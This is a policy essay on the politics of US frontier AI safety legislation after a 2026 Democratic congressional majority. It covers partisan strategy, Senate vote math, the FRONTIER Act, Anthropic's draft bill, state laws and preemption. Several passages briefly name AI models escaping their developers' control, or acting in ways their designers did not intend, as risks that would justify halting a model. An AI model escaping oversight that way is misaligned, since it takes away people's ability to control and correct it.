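Vance and DeSantis would give Republican voters opposite cues on AI regulation. Vance warned European governments against heavy regulation in a February 2025 speech in Paris, and thinks restrictions could give China an advantage, as Stokel-Walker describes. He also dislikes concentrated corporate power and suspects that large developers want rules that would burden smaller competitors. He might therefore accept measures aimed only at the largest companies, but he has mostly cited that suspicion to reject their requests. DeSantis supports state regulation. If both run, the Republican primary could settle the party's position more firmly than anything Trump has said, because voters would choose between candidates who explain their reasons.

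The Democrats differ mainly over which problem comes first. Newsom has the most direct record on frontier models. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so he could present himself as either a friend or a regulator of the industry. Ocasio-Cortez has proposed stopping data center construction. As vice president, Kamala Harris argued in a 2023 speech in London that AI safety should cover present harms, such as faulty health insurance decisions, as well as catastrophes. Pete Buttigieg wrote in 2025 that the country was still underreacting to AI.

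Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, another possible candidate, wrote on December 4 that if there is a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans." In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Kelly (2026) uses the Republicans' race metaphor to argue for an economic program. Any of these Democrats would probably sign a safety bill that reached the White House, but it is less clear which of them would use political capital to get one through Congress.

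### The case for working with both parties

Campaigners who want to keep working with both parties first point out that, because of the filibuster and the veto, no federal safety law can pass before 2029 without some Republican support. This part of their argument is very strong.

They also have to assume that enough Republicans can be persuaded. Opinion among Republican voters is favorable, and a few Republican members of Congress have put their names on bills. But Moran, Collins and Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, are far too few to override a veto. It is more realistic to hope that Trump accepts a bill he can describe as his own. He has said that guardrails are possible, and his administration has already forced a developer to suspend a model, so he seems to object less to government power than to slowing down.

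The weakest assumption in the case for neutrality is that advocates' neutrality affects how Republicans see AI safety. Voters take their cues from politicians and rarely notice how a nonprofit describes itself. Citizens' Climate Lobby's experience suggests that even careful neutrality cannot prevent an issue from becoming partisan. Neutrality may still help with members of Congress and their staff, who know which groups campaigned against their colleagues.

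Critics of this strategy can reply that it rewards the party that has rejected the cause. Trump calls safety advocates conspirators, and they respond by toning down their criticism of him. Democrats control both chambers and want to legislate. If every bill must satisfy the most reluctant Republicans, those Republicans decide what is in it, and Congress may pass a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones.

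That is a serious drawback, but it comes from the filibuster and the veto, and advocates would face it whatever they called themselves. Attacking Republicans would not produce a stronger statute before 2029. Advocates can also refuse a bad bargain, since the existing state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. But they can't easily win back a Republican sponsor they have helped to defeat.

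### The case for letting Democrats own the issue

The alternative is to accept that Trump has made AI safety a Democratic cause and to use the Democrats' enthusiasm. A party gives the issues it owns hearings, staff and a place in its platform. Health care is the best precedent, since Democrats owned it for decades before passing the 2010 reform without Republican votes.

This strategy assumes that Democrats will one day hold the presidency and both chambers, with either 60 senators or the will to weaken the filibuster. That can't happen before 2029 and might not happen then. The strategy also assumes that waiting is acceptable. Trahan has strong partisan reasons to save the issue for 2028 but disagrees, arguing that the risks don't depend on when elections are held and that the next president will inherit whatever Congress has built by then.

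The strategy also requires Democrats to prioritize catastrophic risk once they have power, and there is reason to doubt they would. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), the political scientist Patrick Egan found that parties own issues because their activists care most about them, and that parties are less responsive to public opinion on the issues they own. If Democrats owned AI as an issue, they would therefore answer mainly to unions and environmentalists, and the public's agreement on keeping AI under human control would not by itself change that.

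The strongest objection to Democrats owning the issue of AI safety is that Republicans would learn to oppose it. Now, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Research on partisan cues predicts that this share would fall if every prominent supporter of safety rules were a Democrat. Republican sponsors of those rules would also become easy targets in primaries. Advocates would lose their bipartisan minority in Congress and might never gain a majority.

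Defenders can answer that Trump has already given the cue, so advocates have little left to protect. They can add that competition between the parties sometimes moves both in the same direction. In 1970, President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic opponent for 1972, each tried to look tougher than the other on pollution, and the Clean Air Act ended up stronger than either had first proposed. Rogers and Collins may have been responding to similar pressure in September.

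The history of the Clean Air Act supports making the parties compete over an issue more than it supports tying the issue to one party. Nixon competed for environmental voters because he thought he could still win them, and because no Republican leader had told the party's supporters that concern about clean air was a hoax. Vance or DeSantis could likewise decide in 2028 that voters concerned about AI safety are winnable, but they are less likely to if the safety movement has become part of the Democratic campaign by then.

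Working with both parties is therefore the better choice at least until Trump leaves office, mainly because a federal law needs Republican votes and his acceptance. Individual groups can still take sides, with Democratic groups pressing Democrats to include frontier models in their plans and others defending Republicans who sponsor safety bills. Working with both parties would stop making sense if Republican voters' support for safety fell sharply, or if Moran or Obernolte lost a primary because of AI.

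## What party alignment does to the passage, strength and lifespan of AI safety laws

A party's support for AI safety rules can affect whether a law passes, how much it requires of developers, and how long it lasts. A change that helps with one of these can hurt another. If Democrats removed a bill's provision for halting dangerous models, they might win enough Republican votes to pass it. The law would probably also last longer with support from both parties, but it would be weaker.

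The tech industry's return towards the Democrats could have similarly mixed effects. Companies that want to please the new majority may stop fighting its bills, but they may also get more say in what the bills contain.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, counting two independents. By December 2 they had won 259 House seats, with three races undecided, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). The undecided races were two Louisiana runoffs set for December 12 and a Minnesota race that went to a recount, in which the Democrat led by 324 votes.

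| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259–262 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 | 16–18% |

These figures assume that everyone votes and that Democrats stay united. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might win a dozen or more, because few senators are near the middle. If so, it might have the 11 Republicans needed to override a veto in the Senate. But voting to override means openly defying the president, and some of the dozen would probably be unwilling to do that.

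Democrats disagree about whether to change the filibuster (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*). Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on December 1, has not committed either way since the election (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Abolishing the filibuster would not get an AI law past Trump's veto.

*Non-Party Government* (2019), by the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee, examined the votes on laws that Congress enacted between 1973 and 2016. Congress became far more partisan in that period, but most laws, including landmark ones, still passed with the support of most of the minority party in at least one chamber. Curry and Lee's *The Limits of Party* (2020) found that majority parties failed to enact anything on roughly half of their priorities.

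Bills that only one party likes tend to fail, and the count leaves out failed bills, so it doesn't show that the parties agree on most things. But the pattern does suggest that an AI safety law is more likely to pass with dozens of Republican votes than with exactly four in the Senate.

Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that Congress must pass every year, according to an analyst in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Republicans and Trump would then have to accept the rules or block a bill such as the defense budget.

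The majority can use some of its powers without passing a law. In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers had not intended. From January, Democrats can use subpoenas to compel answers. Those answers would give Congress some of the information an incident-reporting law would, but only while Democrats run the committees.

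Democrats also have other priorities. Their plan for the first 100 days includes reversing cuts to Medicaid and restoring tax credits for health insurance, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Schumer has promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect several camps on AI, including one that would start with disclosure rules that states already have and another that wants audits of frontier models. A party insider told them that there is no plan, only competing factions.

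### What the bills and state laws require

| Measure | Main duties | Enforcement | Effect on state laws | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports, and outside assessment of the largest developers | Fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incidents | Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors |
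| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic evaluation by registered outsiders | A federal judge can halt a model | Overrides some rules on disclosure and incidents | Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, test summaries, incident reports | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | None | Scott Wiener, Anthropic |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Alex Bores, Governor Kathy Hochul |
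| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety standards and a yearly independent audit | Auditors check whether the developer kept to its standards | None | The state's Democratic majority |

The FRONTIER Act sets three tiers of requirements for AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor to check that it does. Developers in the top tier, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must hire an "independent verification organization" that the department has licensed.

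The auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, much as in Illinois. The verification organization judges whether the company's safety measures are good enough, which no state law in the table requires. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and two competent evaluators could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

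The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The coverage of internal use matters because a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it. But "imminent" means "present or impending," so the power might not cover a model likely to cause a catastrophe in a year or two.

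Trahan's planned revision would give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest companies. As Trahan describes it, the government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, if a developer fails to adequately address catastrophic risk. A pause apparently would not require imminent danger, which would make the bill much stronger.

The original bill has been in committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It expires when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors have to reintroduce it anyway. The new version will show whether the three Republican sponsors, Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, accept the tougher terms.

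### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). The company listed four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

The draft bill that Anthropic gave to some congressional offices was narrower. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets much the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The list no longer included AI that speeds up AI development. *Anthropic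 wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft only put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

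The critics are right that halting a model through a judge would take longer than through an order from the commerce secretary, and hours could matter if a model were escaping. The best defense of the draft is that an official who can halt models without a court could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the critics' anger led Anthropic to promise a revision.

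The developer that has spent the most on safety politics proposed less regulation than a bill with three Republican sponsors. A company that supports safety laws can also delay a bill, as well as weaken it. Newsquawk (2026), citing a Punchbowl story based on unnamed sources, reported that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI in the autumn, until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the story is accurate, Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was closer to supporting a law than Trump's statements suggest.

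### State laws as the price of a federal one

The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors want one national standard in exchange for new duties, though that exchange can also lose votes. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have suspended many state laws on AI development for three years. It would have left laws on companion chatbots alone but could have overridden all three state frontier AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preempting state laws a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation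 bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed but worse than no law because it would preempt state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but its preemption has no end date. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not "adopt or enforce" requirements that put "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The meaning of "new" is unclear. A court could read it to spare existing duties, but according to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI, so Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is probably right that the election will not end the patchwork of state laws.

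The timing of preemption is also a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned against enacting preemption before methods for evaluating models exist, because that could leave a gap after the state laws are gone. The FRONTIER Act could open such a gap because it would give developers up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, while its preemption clause contains no delay.

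Suppose state laws prevent 2 units of harm a year, and a federal law that overrides them prevents 5. The country gains 3 units a year. If a later administration stops enforcing the federal law and it prevents only 1 unit, the country is worse off than if Congress had done nothing, because the states can't bring their own laws back. Preemption may help a bill pass, but it makes the law's effect depend heavily on who holds the presidency afterwards. Congress could reduce this risk by making the federal law a minimum standard that states can exceed, or by letting state laws take effect again if the Commerce Department misses its deadlines.

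### Action without Congress

*Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) calls the Trump administration's AI policy "hands-off," which is a fair description of its attitude to general rules. The December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the June 2026 order on testing frontier models before release made participation voluntary.

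It poorly describes how the administration treated Anthropic. According to Bullock, White House officials mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced technology, and lifted the restriction within three weeks.

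Export controls let the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because the rules treat giving certain technology to a foreigner there as an export. A company that offers a model online can't easily check every user's nationality, so it may have to cut off access for everyone. Officials can impose these controls without showing that the model is likely to cause a catastrophe.

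An industry with friends in government may therefore avoid new laws but still face intervention, which can be worse for a developer than a law. A company can plan for a yearly audit but not for an official's sudden decision, and companies that are out of favor have the most to fear. This gives even companies that dislike regulation a reason to want a statute.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. An administration might still get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping hacking tools from foreign governments. But the clause would take some discretion away from Trump, who could veto the bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. Philip Wallach of the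 American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Stevenson that such majorities were no longer inconceivable, particularly for bills that return power from the president to Congress.

### What makes a law hard to undo

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that a reform lasts if it breaks up the institutions that supported the old policy, and if organizations then invest in the new one.

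Congress voted in 1978 to phase out government control of airline fares and routes, and later closed the agency responsible. New airlines entered the market and old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, so few companies wanted to go back. The tax reform of 1986 was much less durable than airline deregulation. Congress had removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the same committees could create new ones and the same groups still wanted them, so tax breaks gradually returned.

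The FRONTIER Act would create some investment of this kind. Licensed evaluators would owe much of their income to the law, and developers would hire staff to comply with it. But the evaluators would be small firms whose customers are the companies they assess, so they would struggle to fight those companies in Congress. Investments also take time to create defenders for a law, as the partial repeal of the clean-energy subsidies in 2025 showed.

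*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal programs created since the early 1970s and found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly influenced whether a program survived and how large it stayed. This is a reason to want Republican votes for an AI law even when Democrats could pass it without them.

Opponents can also weaken a law without repealing it. The FRONTIER Act's text offers some protection, with gaps.

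| Threat | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Normally takes 60 votes in the Senate | A future majority could abolish the filibuster |
| Weak rules | Regulators must finish the main rules within 180 days | The commerce secretary appoints the official who writes them |
| Fewer companies covered | The thresholds are in the statute | Regulators can raise them but not lower them |
| No enforcement | State attorneys general can sue over many violations | A federal lawsuit puts theirs on hold |
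| Budget cuts | Developers pay for their own assessments | Congress must still fund the Commerce Department's work |

The bill's biggest gap is that it lets the commerce secretary choose the new under secretary for AI security without Senate confirmation. The Senate usually votes on under secretaries, and that is one of the few powers Democrats will fully control from January. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a Trump appointee would write the minimum standards for safety frameworks and license the evaluators.

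The under secretary could also raise the AI thresholds by regulation, whereas raising the threshold for strict bank supervision in 2018 took 60 votes in the Senate. However, the bill would require the under secretary to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and opponents of an increase could cite that requirement in court.

Agency rules also face a risk from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority with the president's signature. The agency then cannot issue a similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. A new Congress can also cancel rules issued in roughly the last months of the previous one. If regulators finished the AI rules in late 2028, a Republican president and Congress could cancel them in early 2029 without any Democratic votes, which makes the 180-day deadline more important.

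### Whether Trump would sign a strong bill

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He was less sure that Trump would sign it, but thought the Republicans' defeat had made him more likely to. He thought Trump might blame the advisers who had steered him towards the industry, and that AI companies, wary of the new Congress, would tone down their opposition.

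Some evidence supports him. Republican senators have less to gain from loyalty to a president who has just lost them Congress. The administration has already halted a model, so it would be hard for it to object in principle to the government halting models. And if Thune and Cruz really were close to a deal in October, they were already negotiating before the election gave them another reason to.

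Hashim's timetable is much harder to believe. Dodd-Frank took more than a year from the administration's proposal to Obama's signature, even though Democrats had a larger Senate majority and the president wanted the bill. Democrats have yet to agree among themselves on AI. Hashim also argues that their majorities greatly reduce the need to compromise. That is true in the House, but in the Senate they still need four Republican votes, and then either Trump's consent or enough votes to override his veto.

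Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, according to Claims Journal. Three days after the election, he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Casey Burgat, a congressional scholar at George Washington University, told Stevenson he saw little room for bipartisan legislation of any kind.

A stronger bill has worse odds because it gives Trump more reason to veto it. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators instead of 4, plus 28 to 31 Republican representatives. Companies would also fight hardest against a requirement that the government approve new models. A strict bill could well pass the House in 2027, but Congress seems more likely to enact something like the FRONTIER Act's original duties by attaching them to a defense bill at the end of the year. It may be even more likely to pass nothing.

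A serious accident could change this quickly. Ed Mills, a policy research manager at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate." He gave no number, so the claim is hard to test, but Congress did respond to a crash with its strictest financial rules in decades.

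The companies' own party alignment may matter most with Trump himself. Executives who are still close to him could tell him that a law would protect them from sudden suspensions and that he could take credit for it. If they move too far towards the Democrats before he decides whether to sign the bill, they will have less influence over him.
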